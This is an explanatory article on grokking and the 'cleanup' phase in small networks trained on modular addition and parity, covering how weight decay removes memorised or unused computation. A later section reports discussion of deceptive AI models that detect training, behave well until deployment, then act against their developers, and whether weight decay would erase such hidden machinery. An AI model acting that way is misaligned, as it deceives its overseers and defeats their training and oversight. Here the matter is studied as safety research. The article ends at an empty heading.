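# Circuit cleanup after grokking: does it show that training removes unused computation?

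## Grokking, circuits and weight decay

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early but fails on unseen examples until it has trained for much longer on the same data. Researchers study grokking mostly in small networks that learn arithmetic, because they can often work out what the finished network computes. In the best-studied case, the network first stores its training answers, then builds a general method alongside them, and finally loses the stored answers. Researchers call this last phase cleanup and disagree about what it is evidence for.

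### The task and the first observation

The standard task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The experiments wrap at a prime number, often 113, so 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17. The whole task then consists of 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. Experimenters train on a random selection of these pairs and hold back the rest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) and tested on all the others.

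Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60. The network has to infer how the symbols relate from the training pairs alone. If it has only stored those pairs, it should get an unseen pair such as 60 + 70 right about once in 113 tries. Accuracy on unseen pairs therefore shows whether the network has found the rule.

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables for a dozen operations, including modular addition and the composition of permutations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.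 The loss on the held-out pairs rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. When the training set held 25 to 30% of the table for permutations of five objects, removing each further percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the delay largely disappeared and the two accuracy curves rose together.

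Among the training variants that Power and colleagues compared, adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight during training, helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the others. But their famous division run used no weight decay. They switched it off and allowed a million steps to show how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their addition networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any method of keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely).

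### Circuits, and why the loss keeps falling at 100% accuracy

For each input, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer (113 of them on the clock above), and the answer with the highest logit is its output. A circuit is a set of the network's weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use the word only for mechanisms that run all the way from input to logits, so each circuit is a small classifier and a network can add the logits of several. A memorising circuit stores the training examples and gives the right answer only on those. A generalising circuit computes the rule, so it is also right on unseen inputs. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the generalising circuit turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

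The size of a circuit can be measured by its parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient when it produces large logits from a small norm.

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Training, however, lowers the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the margin. The network converts its logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Rearranged, that is

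loss = log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − correct logit)),

with the sum running over all the wrong answers. Suppose the correct logit is 5 and the other 112 are 0. The network answers correctly, but with a probability of only 57%, and the loss is 0.56. Double every logit and the probability rises to 99.5% while the loss drops to 0.005. Double them again and the loss is about 0.0000002. Accuracy was 100% from the start.

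Varma and colleagues prove in general that once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above one lowers the loss, because every difference inside the exponential becomes more negative. The loss never reaches zero, so training always pushes somewhat towards larger outputs, which for most networks means larger weights. This push weakens quickly, because the size of the gradient on the correct logit equals the probability the model still gives to wrong answers, which in the example falls from 0.43 to 0.005 and then to about 0.0000002. By then, even a weak opposing force can decide which weights stay large.

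### Weight decay as an update rule

Weight decay supplies that opposing force. At every training step it shrinks each weight by a fixed small proportion. With plain gradient descent the rule is

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate (the step size), λ is the strength of the decay, and the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Nanda and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 1, so each step multiplied every weight by 0.999 before the gradient had its effect. At that rate a weight with no gradient halves in about 690 steps, and after 10,000 steps it has less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size. These are strong settings. *Typical* decay for training large language models is 0.1, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the default in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, part of a widely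 used machine-learning library, is 0.01. With the learning rate unchanged, that default stretches the halving time to about 69,000 steps.

Weight decay can be coupled or decoupled. Coupled decay, also called L2 regularisation, adds λ/2 times the squared parameter norm to the loss, which adds λ times the weights to the ordinary gradient. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly and does not change the loss.

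L2 regularization and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent, up to a rescaling of the coefficient λ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that they differ under Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. With L2 regularization, Adam also divides the shrinkage term, so weights with a history of large gradients decay less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately, so decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step.

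Papers often use "weight decay" for both Adam's L2 penalty and AdamW's decoupled decay, which makes their results hard to compare. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied arithmetic tasks with some deliberately wrong labels. Stronger decay clearly led to earlier grokking under AdamW, but the trend was not evident under Adam.

Weight decay can also remove computation that is in full use, if it is strong enough to overpower the loss. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, with plain gradient descent, coupled decay and a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. Some runs only memorised the training pairs, some grokked, some never fitted the data, and some fitted the training pairs but later lost them. The example of this forgetting had roughly ten times the decay of the example that grokked, but also a somewhat lower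 learning rate. A weight survives when the gradient keeps replacing what decay takes away, so whether a particular circuit survives depends on how strongly the gradient does this.

### Redundant, idle and rarely used computation

In ordinary speech, "unused" covers several situations in which that replacement is weak, for different reasons. For example, a network could be trained on questions about the 113-hour clock, where nearly all the questions have a plus sign, one in a thousand has a minus sign, and none has a times sign.

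Redundant computation affects training outputs but duplicates what another circuit does on the same inputs. For example, a network might have stored 60 + 70 = 17 and also learned the rule, which gives 17 as well. Deleting the stored answer would make the network a little less confident, but the rule can make up the difference. If it does so with less weight, the total penalty falls when the stored answer is removed.

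The subtraction circuit is used for only one question in a thousand, but nothing else in the network gives the right answer to 60 − 70. Because the loss is averaged over all questions, these rare questions contribute only a small gradient towards keeping the circuit. That gradient grows as the circuit weakens, because the network assigns more probability to wrong answers. Whether the circuit survives depends on where the gradient and weight decay balance.

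Suppose, finally, that earlier training on other data left behind some machinery that responds only to a times sign. It is now idle: it has no effect on the output for any training input, and the gradient on its weights is zero. Plain gradient descent without decay would leave it exactly as it was. Decoupled decay would shrink it at every step with nothing to oppose it. (This assumes that the machinery has weights of its own. If it borrows weights from the addition circuit, the loss holds those in place for addition's sake.)

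*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained on 1,200 random strings of thirty 1s and 0s. Its task was to determine whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s, so the other 27 were irrelevant. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty digits. When it generalised, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits shrank to almost nothing. The network had used those weights to store the memorised training answers until it could use the three-digit rule instead, so weight decay removed weights that had become redundant, not weights that had never been used.

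The experiment also needed a particular kind of weight decay. Pearce and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pulls equally hard on small and large weights. They note that the more usual squared penalty favours many small weights and left redundant neurons behind on this task.

General descriptions of the mechanism are ambiguous in the same way. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), once a network has fitted the training data, weight decay reduces the weight norm along directions in which small changes leave the training outputs unchanged. That could happen by shrinking an idle weight, or by weakening the stored answers while strengthening the rule by a matching amount. An observer who knows only that the norm fell and the training outputs stayed the same cannot tell which happened.

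The distinction matters beyond arithmetic because some people have hoped that ordinary training would remove hidden goal-directed machinery from AI systems. This machinery would serve an aim the developers did not intend and never help the system predict its training data, so it would be idle, or nearly so, throughout training. If cleanup removes only redundant circuits, it is weak evidence that training would affect such machinery.

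The role of weight decay is also open. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing weight decay from a network that had already grokked a task on nested brackets, then continuing to train it, lowered accuracy by only 0.009. The paper concludes from this that decay drives a later compression of the network, not generalisation. But the test began after the network had generalised, so it shows that the general method can persist without decay and leaves open what decay contributed earlier.

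On the erosion view, cleanup is an example of how training tends to remove any computation that the loss does not preserve, whether or not a replacement exists. On the substitution view, cleanup shows only that training removes a circuit when a more efficient one already covers the same inputs. Others think that cleanup does not require weight decay, and that ordinary optimisation can remove the memorising circuit.

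## What happens in the cleanup phase

All three views rely mainly on one network, a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on the 113-hour clock and then reverse-engineered. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, and turns each number into a list of 128 values called its embedding. Four attention heads carry information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where a layer of 512 neurons processes it. A final matrix converts the neurons' activity into the 113 logits.

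Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each AdamW update used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step. The network fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs and began to answer unseen pairs correctly after roughly 10,000.

### How the finished network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the finished weights. The network turns addition into rotation:

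1. The embedding places every number on a circle. Counting up by one moves the position by k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 14, the number 60 lies at 49/113 of a turn (60 × 14 = 840, which is seven full turns and 49 left over) and 70 lies at 76/113. The network represents each position by its cosine and its sine.
2. The attention heads and neurons add the two angles. Writing w for 2πk/113, they use the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). In the example, 49 and 76 make 125, which is one full turn and 12/113.
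3. The last matrix compares the result with every candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a+b−c)), which is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine from the previous step. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The number 17 lies at exactly 12/113 of a turn, so 17 gets the highest score.
4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency separates the candidates poorly. At frequency 14, the number 25 lies at 11/113 of a turn, right next to 17, and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the two numbers lie almost half a turn apart, and 25 scores −0.99. The number 33 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is clearly negative. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose scores all peak at the right answer and largely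 cancel elsewhere.

Several observations support this reading. The embedding had substantial weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made substantial use of only five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

The stronger evidence comes from ablation, which means deleting a component and measuring the loss again. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, so the rest of the logits was slightly harmful noise. The network answers correctly at either loss, but the drop shows that cleanup had not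 removed everything the network didn't need.

### Separating the rule from the stored answers

Nanda and colleagues could apply the same kind of deletion to snapshots of the network from earlier in training. The logits for all 12,769 pairs form a grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. The rule uses only a few of these waves. Stored answers follow no regular pattern, so they should spread thinly over all of them. This makes it possible, at least roughly, to delete the rule and keep the stored answers, or the reverse.

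To compute the restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues kept only a constant and the 20 waves that belong to the sums at the five key frequencies, then measured the loss again. The result indicates how well the rule would do alone. If the rule already worked but stored answers still interfered with it, the restricted loss would be low while the test loss (the loss on unseen pairs) stayed high.

The excluded loss reverses this by deleting the key frequencies and keeping everything else, and it is measured only on training pairs. This loss would stay low if stored answers were still enough for those pairs, so a high value means that the network can no longer answer even its training pairs without the rule.

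They also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how concentrated the weights are in a few frequencies.

### The three phases

| Measure | Memorisation (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to 9,400) | Cleanup (to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat and low | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
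| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls with the training loss, so the network fits its training pairs without using the frequencies it later relies on.

The training and test losses show no visible change for the next 8,000 epochs, but the excluded loss rises throughout circuit formation. If the rule were simply forming on top of an intact store of answers, deleting the rule would leave the training answers correct and the excluded loss low. The rise therefore suggests that the stored answers are already weakening long before the phase called cleanup. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly over the same period.

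The general circuit was also working before test accuracy jumped. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in snapshots of the network, accuracy rose earlier than it did in the full network. The full network lagged because the stored answers, which favour the right answer on training pairs as the rule does, add more or less arbitrary logits on unseen pairs. The network gets an unseen pair wrong whenever one of these logits exceeds the one the rule gives to the right answer.

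The network had not quite finished learning the rule when cleanup began, though. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bent at about the time test loss started to drop. The jump in accuracy probably reflects both a stronger rule and weaker interference.

During cleanup, the sum of squared weights fell sharply and the Gini coefficient rose sharply as the weights became concentrated in a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which favours dropping the stored answers because the complete rule solves the task with less weight. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the rule did not form.

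The decay rate allows a rough check on this account. At these settings, a weight with no gradient would shrink to about a three-thousandth of its size over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The training loss must therefore have been maintaining whatever was still spoiling the test answers at epoch 9,400. Cleanup then lasted 4,600 epochs, enough for such a weight to shrink to about 1% of its size. This timing is consistent with the idea that the loss supported the stored answers while they helped on training pairs and largely stopped once the rule gave the same answers.

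Four more runs from different random starting weights went through the same phases. Each used three or four key frequencies, and the frequencies varied between runs. Memorisation ended at about epoch 1,400 in every run, but the timing of the later phases varied. The amount of training data mattered more than the starting weights. With 60% of the pairs or more, the network generalised at once and had no long memorised stage to clean up. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

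When the model was trained on addition modulo 53, a smaller modulus, the usual weight decay never produced generalisation, but decay five times as strong did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorising so few pairs takes little total weight, so only strong decay favours learning the rule.

### A case where the weights are visible

In the clock network, the same matrices hold both the memorised answers and the rule, and the two can be separated only with a Fourier transform. The parity task of Pearce and colleagues avoids this problem. The network has to determine whether the number of 1s among the first three digits is odd, so any weight attached to the other 27 digits can be useful only for memorising.

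Most weights in this network moved smoothly from the memorised solution to the general one. Test loss fell sharply at the end, when the last weights on the irrelevant digits disappeared. One stray digit can flip an answer, so test performance stays poor until nearly all the interference is gone.

The training loss rose slightly just before the network generalised, because weight decay was shrinking the weights. Weight decay was therefore removing computation that still lowered the training loss a little.

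Pearce and colleagues also trained more than a thousand networks on this task with different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks memorised the training answers and did not generalise. With somewhat more, they memorised first and generalised later. Even stronger decay made training and test loss fall together, and the strongest decay stopped the networks from learning anything. A separate cleanup phase appears only in the middle of this range.

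### Permutations

The phases might have depended on modular addition being an unusually tidy task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested this in *A Toy Model of Universality* using groups, which are sets of operations that combine in pairs, such as rotations of a clock hand or rearrangements of a row of objects. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. It trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs with the same learning rate and decay as the clock network, but had no attention heads and only 128 neurons.

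The rule they found generalises the one for the clock. The network represents each rearrangement by a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and scores each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. On a clock, the matrices are rotations and the scores are the cosines described above. For rearrangements, the main network used two sets of matrices. In the first, each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether the rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The second consists of four-by-four matrices that identify each rearrangement completely.

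The same phases appeared but took much longer. Memorisation lasted to about epoch 2,000, circuit formation to 87,000 and cleanup to 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorisation, fell gradually and then dropped sharply. As with the clock, reducing the logits to what the rule predicts lowered the loss by 70%. Part of the neurons' activity did not fit the rule. Chughtai and colleagues found that deleting it made no difference, and they suspect that it is a by-product of the way neurons multiply. The small amount of noise left in a finished network may thus come from its imperfect implementation of the rule rather than from memorisation.

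Cleanup here took 33,000 epochs. Weight decay alone would have halved a weight nearly 48 times in that period, leaving almost nothing of it after the first third. The slow pace suggests that the training loss kept supporting the stored answers for most of cleanup, and that this support weakened only as the rule grew stronger.

At the very end of training the restricted loss rose slightly, which Chughtai and colleagues explain as weight decay giving up a little of the rule's performance for smaller weights. On that explanation, cleanup does more than remove memorised answers, because decay also trimmed the circuit still in use.

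Chughtai and colleagues also report that some of the smaller networks discarded the plus-or-minus-one part of the rule late in training, after they had generalised. Here too, something else took over the job, a larger set of matrices that did more for generalisation. The discarded part held for every input, seen or unseen, so training can remove more than memorisation. The researchers mention this only in passing and do not say how often it happened.

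### Which neurons disappear

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, tracked individual neurons during cleanup. They used a larger version of the parity problem, with 40 digits, three of them relevant, and 1,000 training examples. They trained a network with one layer of 1,000 neurons using plain stochastic gradient descent and coupled weight decay. Their hinge loss becomes exactly zero on an example once the network answers it with a sufficient margin. After that point, unlike cross-entropy, it does not push the network to enlarge its outputs.

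At each stage they deleted neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The remaining neurons determine its behaviour. Their number fell by orders of magnitude when the network generalised, and ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in five runs.

These numbers match known ways to compute the rule. A standard construction uses eight neurons, one for each combination of the three relevant digits, and a variant uses six. Merrill and colleagues also describe a solution with four neurons, but none of their networks learned it, so cleanup ended with a small circuit but not the one with the fewest neurons.

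The neurons that dominated during memorisation grew slightly before the transition and then died out. The neurons that later implemented the rule were inactive at first and then grew rapidly. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. They attribute the thinning to weight decay, because the thinning began as soon as the training loss was close to zero. A run with a tenth of the weight decay showed the same pattern.

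In this network, the memorised answers and the rule occupied largely separate neurons, and the weights of most neurons went to zero. This is removal in a fairly literal sense, and none of the other experiments comes as close to showing a memorising circuit vanish. The rule's neurons started growing before the others disappeared, which fits the substitution view but does not exclude the erosion view, on which the old neurons would have faded once the training loss, for whatever reason, no longer maintained their weights.

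### Weaker frequencies within each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of what weight decay removes. He and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2. At the start, every neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, which then grow at different speeds. The frequency that starts out largest, and whose input and output weights are best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

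Most of the structure of the rule was already visible by the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200. Each neuron had a leading frequency mixed with smaller amounts of the others, and this noisy mixture fitted the training pairs without generalising. Cleanup then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron.

Cleanup happened in two stages. Up to about step 10,000, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay pruned the rest, and test loss dropped sharply. After that, training loss was close to zero, weight decay dominated, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. At these settings, a weight with no gradient takes about 3,500 steps to halve, which helps explain why the second stage was slow.

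The overall size of the weights was still rising during the first, faster stage and fell only in the second. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the sum of squared weights was already falling during circuit formation and dropped most sharply in cleanup. A falling weight norm is therefore not a reliable sign of when a network discards its memorised answers, because growth in the weights that implement the rule can hide shrinkage in the others.

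The two accounts also disagree about what cleanup removes. In the parity network, separate neurons handled memorisation. In the network of He and colleagues, memorisation consisted of impurities in the same neurons that implemented the rule, and these impurities may not count as a circuit. Removing a separate mechanism differs from refining an unfinished one, although the test curves look much the same in both cases.

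### Reading removal off losses and norms

Nanda and colleagues found that, late in training, the logits outside the key frequencies were no longer enough to answer the training pairs, and the weights became smaller and more concentrated. They explain these measurements as the removal of a memorising circuit. They reverse-engineered the rule in detail, but neither they nor Chughtai and colleagues did the same for the stored answers. In both studies, "memorisation" is whatever remains after subtracting the rule.

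The subtraction works cleanly only if the stored answers aren't concentrated in a particular part of the network. Chughtai and colleagues state this as an assumption behind the restricted loss. If memorisation relied heavily on the key frequencies, deleting them would damage it too, and the excluded loss would rise even if the network still had its stored answers before the deletion. The assumption may not hold in every network, because Pearce and colleagues report a small one, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising while its embedding still had a periodic structure.

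The stored answers also have some structure, so the early solution is partly a lookup table and partly a simple rule. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and found that, before grokking, it could already answer an unseen pair such as 60 + 70 if 70 + 60 was among its training pairs. It had no such advantage on division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer. The early network of He and colleagues also answered mirrored pairs correctly and failed on all other unseen pairs, though its design guarantees the symmetry.

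The logits left after the subtraction also contain more than memorisation. If a network had only the key frequencies left, removing them would make it guess evenly among the 113 answers, for a loss of 4.73. In the four additional runs of Nanda and colleagues, the loss without the key frequencies was between 6.5 and 11, because the leftover logits still favoured particular wrong answers. A high excluded loss therefore does not prove that the network contains nothing besides the key frequencies.

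None of these measurements shows what happened to the individual weights in the clock transformer. The weights that stored the answers may have shrunk to zero, as most neurons did in the parity network, or the gradient may have changed them so that they help compute the rule.

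## The case that weight decay removes whatever training does not use

Weight decay shrinks weights regardless of what they do. On the erosion view, this explains cleanup, and a memorising circuit fades as any other computation would once the training loss stopped supporting it. The view appeals to people who worry about hidden computation in AI systems because it implies that weight decay would remove that too if the training loss didn't support it.

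### "Use it or lose it"

A commenter put the idea in those words under *Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes on discouraging deception in AI models. The notes concern a model whose goals differ from its developers' goals, and which can tell when it is in training and behaves well until deployment. Such a model needs machinery that determines when and how it turns against its developers, and that machinery never runs during training. *Training Trace Priors* therefore proposes recording how often each part of a model switches on during training, and penalising models with parts that hardly ever switch on.

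The commenter suggested weight decay as a simpler, partial solution but doubted that it would work. The suggestion was for networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. A layer with zero weights does nothing in such a network, so any real computation should involve nonzero weights. If a set of weights does not affect the loss, no gradient opposes the decay, so the weights shrink towards zero.

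In the replies, participants debated whether hidden machinery would have weights of its own. One objected that the check for "am I in deployment?" might run in a different part of the network for each input, so that no weight stays idle throughout training. The commenter answered that decay would also penalise the weights that choose the location, and asked what would push training towards such an arrangement. The other participant gave the example of a network that works as an interpreter, a general mechanism for carrying out the steps of a program written in some internal language. If the program contains loops, the input affects which layer reaches the check, even without any mechanism for hiding it. Decay would then leave the weights that run the check in place, because every other task depends on the same interpreter.

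The commenter also described a worse case, in which a deceptive circuit helps with the training task and training cannot find an honest alternative nearby that performs as well. "Use it or lose it" does not protect against this, because the circuit is in use.

Alex Lawsen, who has worked on AI grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, went further and expected a deceptive model's real goal to drift during training. Such a model will try to please its overseers whatever its goal is, so training does nothing to preserve that goal. In a follow-up comment, Lawsen argued that weight decay should simplify whatever it can without harming the training loss, so the goal should move towards one that the network can represent more simply. The same pressure would push a well-intentioned model towards a simple substitute for its goal, unless the model noticed at once and helped its developers freeze the relevant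 weights. Lawsen based this intuition mostly on the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues had described.

Lawsen's prediction goes further than the commenter's. A deceptive model uses its goal all the time, since the goal is its reason for behaving well. Only the content of the goal could change without affecting behavior in training, where a model that secretly wants to collect stamps would act the same as one that secretly wants to win at chess. Weight decay would therefore have to replace a working part with one that has smaller weights, which is harder than shrinking an unused part.

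### The half-life of an unsupported weight

For a weight with no gradient, the update rule reduces to multiplication by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. After t steps,

weight = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting weight ≈ e^(−ηλt) × starting weight,

so the weight halves every ln 2 / (ηλ) steps. In the clock network, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, that is 693 steps.

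A circuit fades faster than its weights, because its output depends on several of them multiplied together. If the signal passes through two weight matrices and every weight in both halves, the output falls to about a quarter. At the clock network's settings, the shrinkage looks like this:

| Steps without a gradient | Each weight falls to | Output through two matrices falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 693 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
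| 2,300 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 4,600 (length of cleanup) | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| 8,000 (length of circuit formation) | 1/3,000 | 1/9,000,000 |

The gradient can cancel this shrinkage. Under plain gradient descent, a weight holds steady when the gradient pushes it away from zero with a strength of λ times the weight. At λ = 1 that takes a strong push, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has only tiny gradients. But the clock network was trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that even a tiny one can keep a weight from shrinking if its sign stays the same. Decay therefore reliably erases a weight only if the gradient is zero or keeps changing sign, and it may not erase a weight that merely has little effect on the loss.

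### A fast fit followed by a slow drift

Two theoretical papers describe how weak weight decay changes a whole network, rather than a single weight, after the network has fitted its training data.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) starts with a model that has only two weights. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 adds correctly in general. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reached about (0, 2) within roughly ten steps, which brought the training loss close to zero. Over the next few hundred steps, they moved along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1), the point on that line with the smallest norm, and test loss fell. Weaker weight decay kept the weights closer to the line but slowed this movement.

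The example becomes more telling if the model's output is rewritten as

½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

On the training example x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the second term never affects a training output and is idle in the strict sense. Its coefficient was −1 in the starting weights, and the fast fit did not change it. With weights (0, 2), the model therefore answers 3 + 1 with 2, because the idle term subtracts 2 from the right answer. Decay then shrinks the idle term to zero, nothing replaces it, and the model can add.

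Even in this example, which is about as clear a case for the erosion view as one could build, weight decay removed a particular unused combination of the two weights, rather than an unused weight. Both weights were in use, and w₁ rose from 0 to 1 while w₂ fell from 2 to 1.

Muşat then proves a general version for smooth networks that have more weights than they need to fit the data, with squared-error loss, infinitesimally small steps and vanishingly weak decay. The central object is the zero-loss set, which contains every setting of the weights that fits the training data exactly. (In the example it is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2.) The proof has two parts:

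1. The network stays close to the zero-loss set. Training never increases the sum of the loss and the decay penalty, and at the moment of perfect fit that sum consists of the penalty alone. The loss can therefore never exceed the initial penalty, which is as small as one likes if the decay is weak enough.
2. Close to the set, the gradient of the loss points almost straight back towards it and has almost no component along it. Decay therefore supplies all the movement along the set, and moves the network in whichever available direction reduces the norm fastest.

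Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe the same process for general training losses. In the limit of weak decay, training first follows the path it would have taken without decay, until it settles on a surface where the gradient of the loss is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength, it begins to drift along that surface in the direction that reduces the weight norm. Their experiments on synthetic regression tasks agreed with this. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so 1/λ corresponds to 1,000 steps at the clock network's settings. Halving the decay should roughly double the wait before the drift begins.

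This theory supports the erosion view for unused circuits that have their own weights. Those weights don't help fit any training example, so nothing stops them from shrinking to zero. But the theory implies that rarely used circuits survive. The zero-loss set contains only weight settings that fit every training example, so a circuit that one example depends on is as secure as one that all of them depend on. This result assumes vanishingly weak decay. With decay as strong as in the grokking experiments, one example may not be enough to preserve a circuit.

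The drift also follows the local slope of the norm, so it can stop at a local minimum before it reaches the solution with the smallest norm. The parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, which were trained with a different loss, ended with six or eight neurons although four would have been enough.

Muşat also simulated a case in which training error plays no part. The network had 512 neurons and learned to add modulo 37 from 70% of the pairs. At every step, Muşat set the second layer to the smallest weights that fitted the training pairs exactly, so the training loss was always zero, and moved the first layer in the direction that reduced the total norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, by which time the network had arranged the numbers on circles, as the clock network does.

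So pressure to reduce the norm can produce the rule even when no training error is left to correct. But the second layer of this network never contained unused weight, because it was always the smallest one that could fit the training pairs. A lower-norm way of fitting those pairs replaced a higher-norm one. The result supports the claim that norm reduction drives grokking, but norm reduction acts on more than unused parts.

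Neither theory covers the clock network exactly. Muşat's proofs exclude cross-entropy, the loss that Nanda and colleagues used. Boursier and colleagues assume that training without decay converges, but with cross-entropy it doesn't, because the loss never reaches zero. A network trained with cross-entropy is always balancing decay against a weak push for the weights to grow, rather than drifting along a surface where the gradient is zero.

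### Measuring what decay moves

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* measures this balance directly in two networks, both trained with AdamW. The first, a transformer with about 150,000 weights, was trained on only 50 strings of brackets to track how deeply nested each position is. The second, with about 1.5 million weights, was trained on 2,048 pairs from SCAN, a task that involves translating commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. Every run with a weight decay of 1 grokked, and no run without weight decay did.

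Each AdamW update is the exact sum of a gradient part and a decay part. The study took five successive updates to the attention weights, found the single direction that accounted for most of their movement (the "spectral edge" of the title), and measured how much of the movement along it came from each part. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of this movement on brackets and 89% on SCAN. At grokking, decay supplied about 95% on brackets and 99.8% on SCAN. Gradient and decay pushed the same way along this direction but opposed each other along some of the directions that accounted for less movement.

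These figures support the erosion view only in part, because they cover a single direction and the shift from gradient to weight decay did not last on every task. Late in training, the gradient's share was back at 87% on brackets but stayed at about 2% on SCAN. On modular arithmetic, the gradient remained active along the dominant direction after grokking. The shift to decay is therefore clearest on SCAN, where the network had far more weights than the task required, and weakest on modular arithmetic, the kind of task for which Nanda and colleagues described cleanup.

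The network also relied on the part that decay was gradually compressing. Nudging the weights along the dominant direction hardly changed the output, which fits the idea that the weights can move that way without harm. But deleting everything the bracket network's attention weights had along the top two directions lowered accuracy by between 0.26 and 0.62, depending on the stage of training. Deleting two random directions had no effect.

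The experiment in which decay stopped after grokking also supports this case. Accuracy barely fell, but the norm of the weights ended at 40.4 instead of 15.3, and the internal representation changed. A linear probe (a simple model that tries to read a quantity off the network's activity as a weighted sum) recovered the nesting depth with a score of 0.85 with decay on, 0.99 with decay off, and 0.71 with decay doubled, where 1 is perfect. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.99 in every case, so the network kept the information but, with decay on, stored it in a form that was harder to read.

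The recovery matters for the erosion view because the gradient would not rebuild unused circuitry that decay had erased, so that circuitry should not return when decay stops. The easily readable encoding did return, and with decay off only the gradient could have brought it back. Decay had therefore been suppressing an encoding that would have lowered the training loss.

### Circuits that other examples wear down

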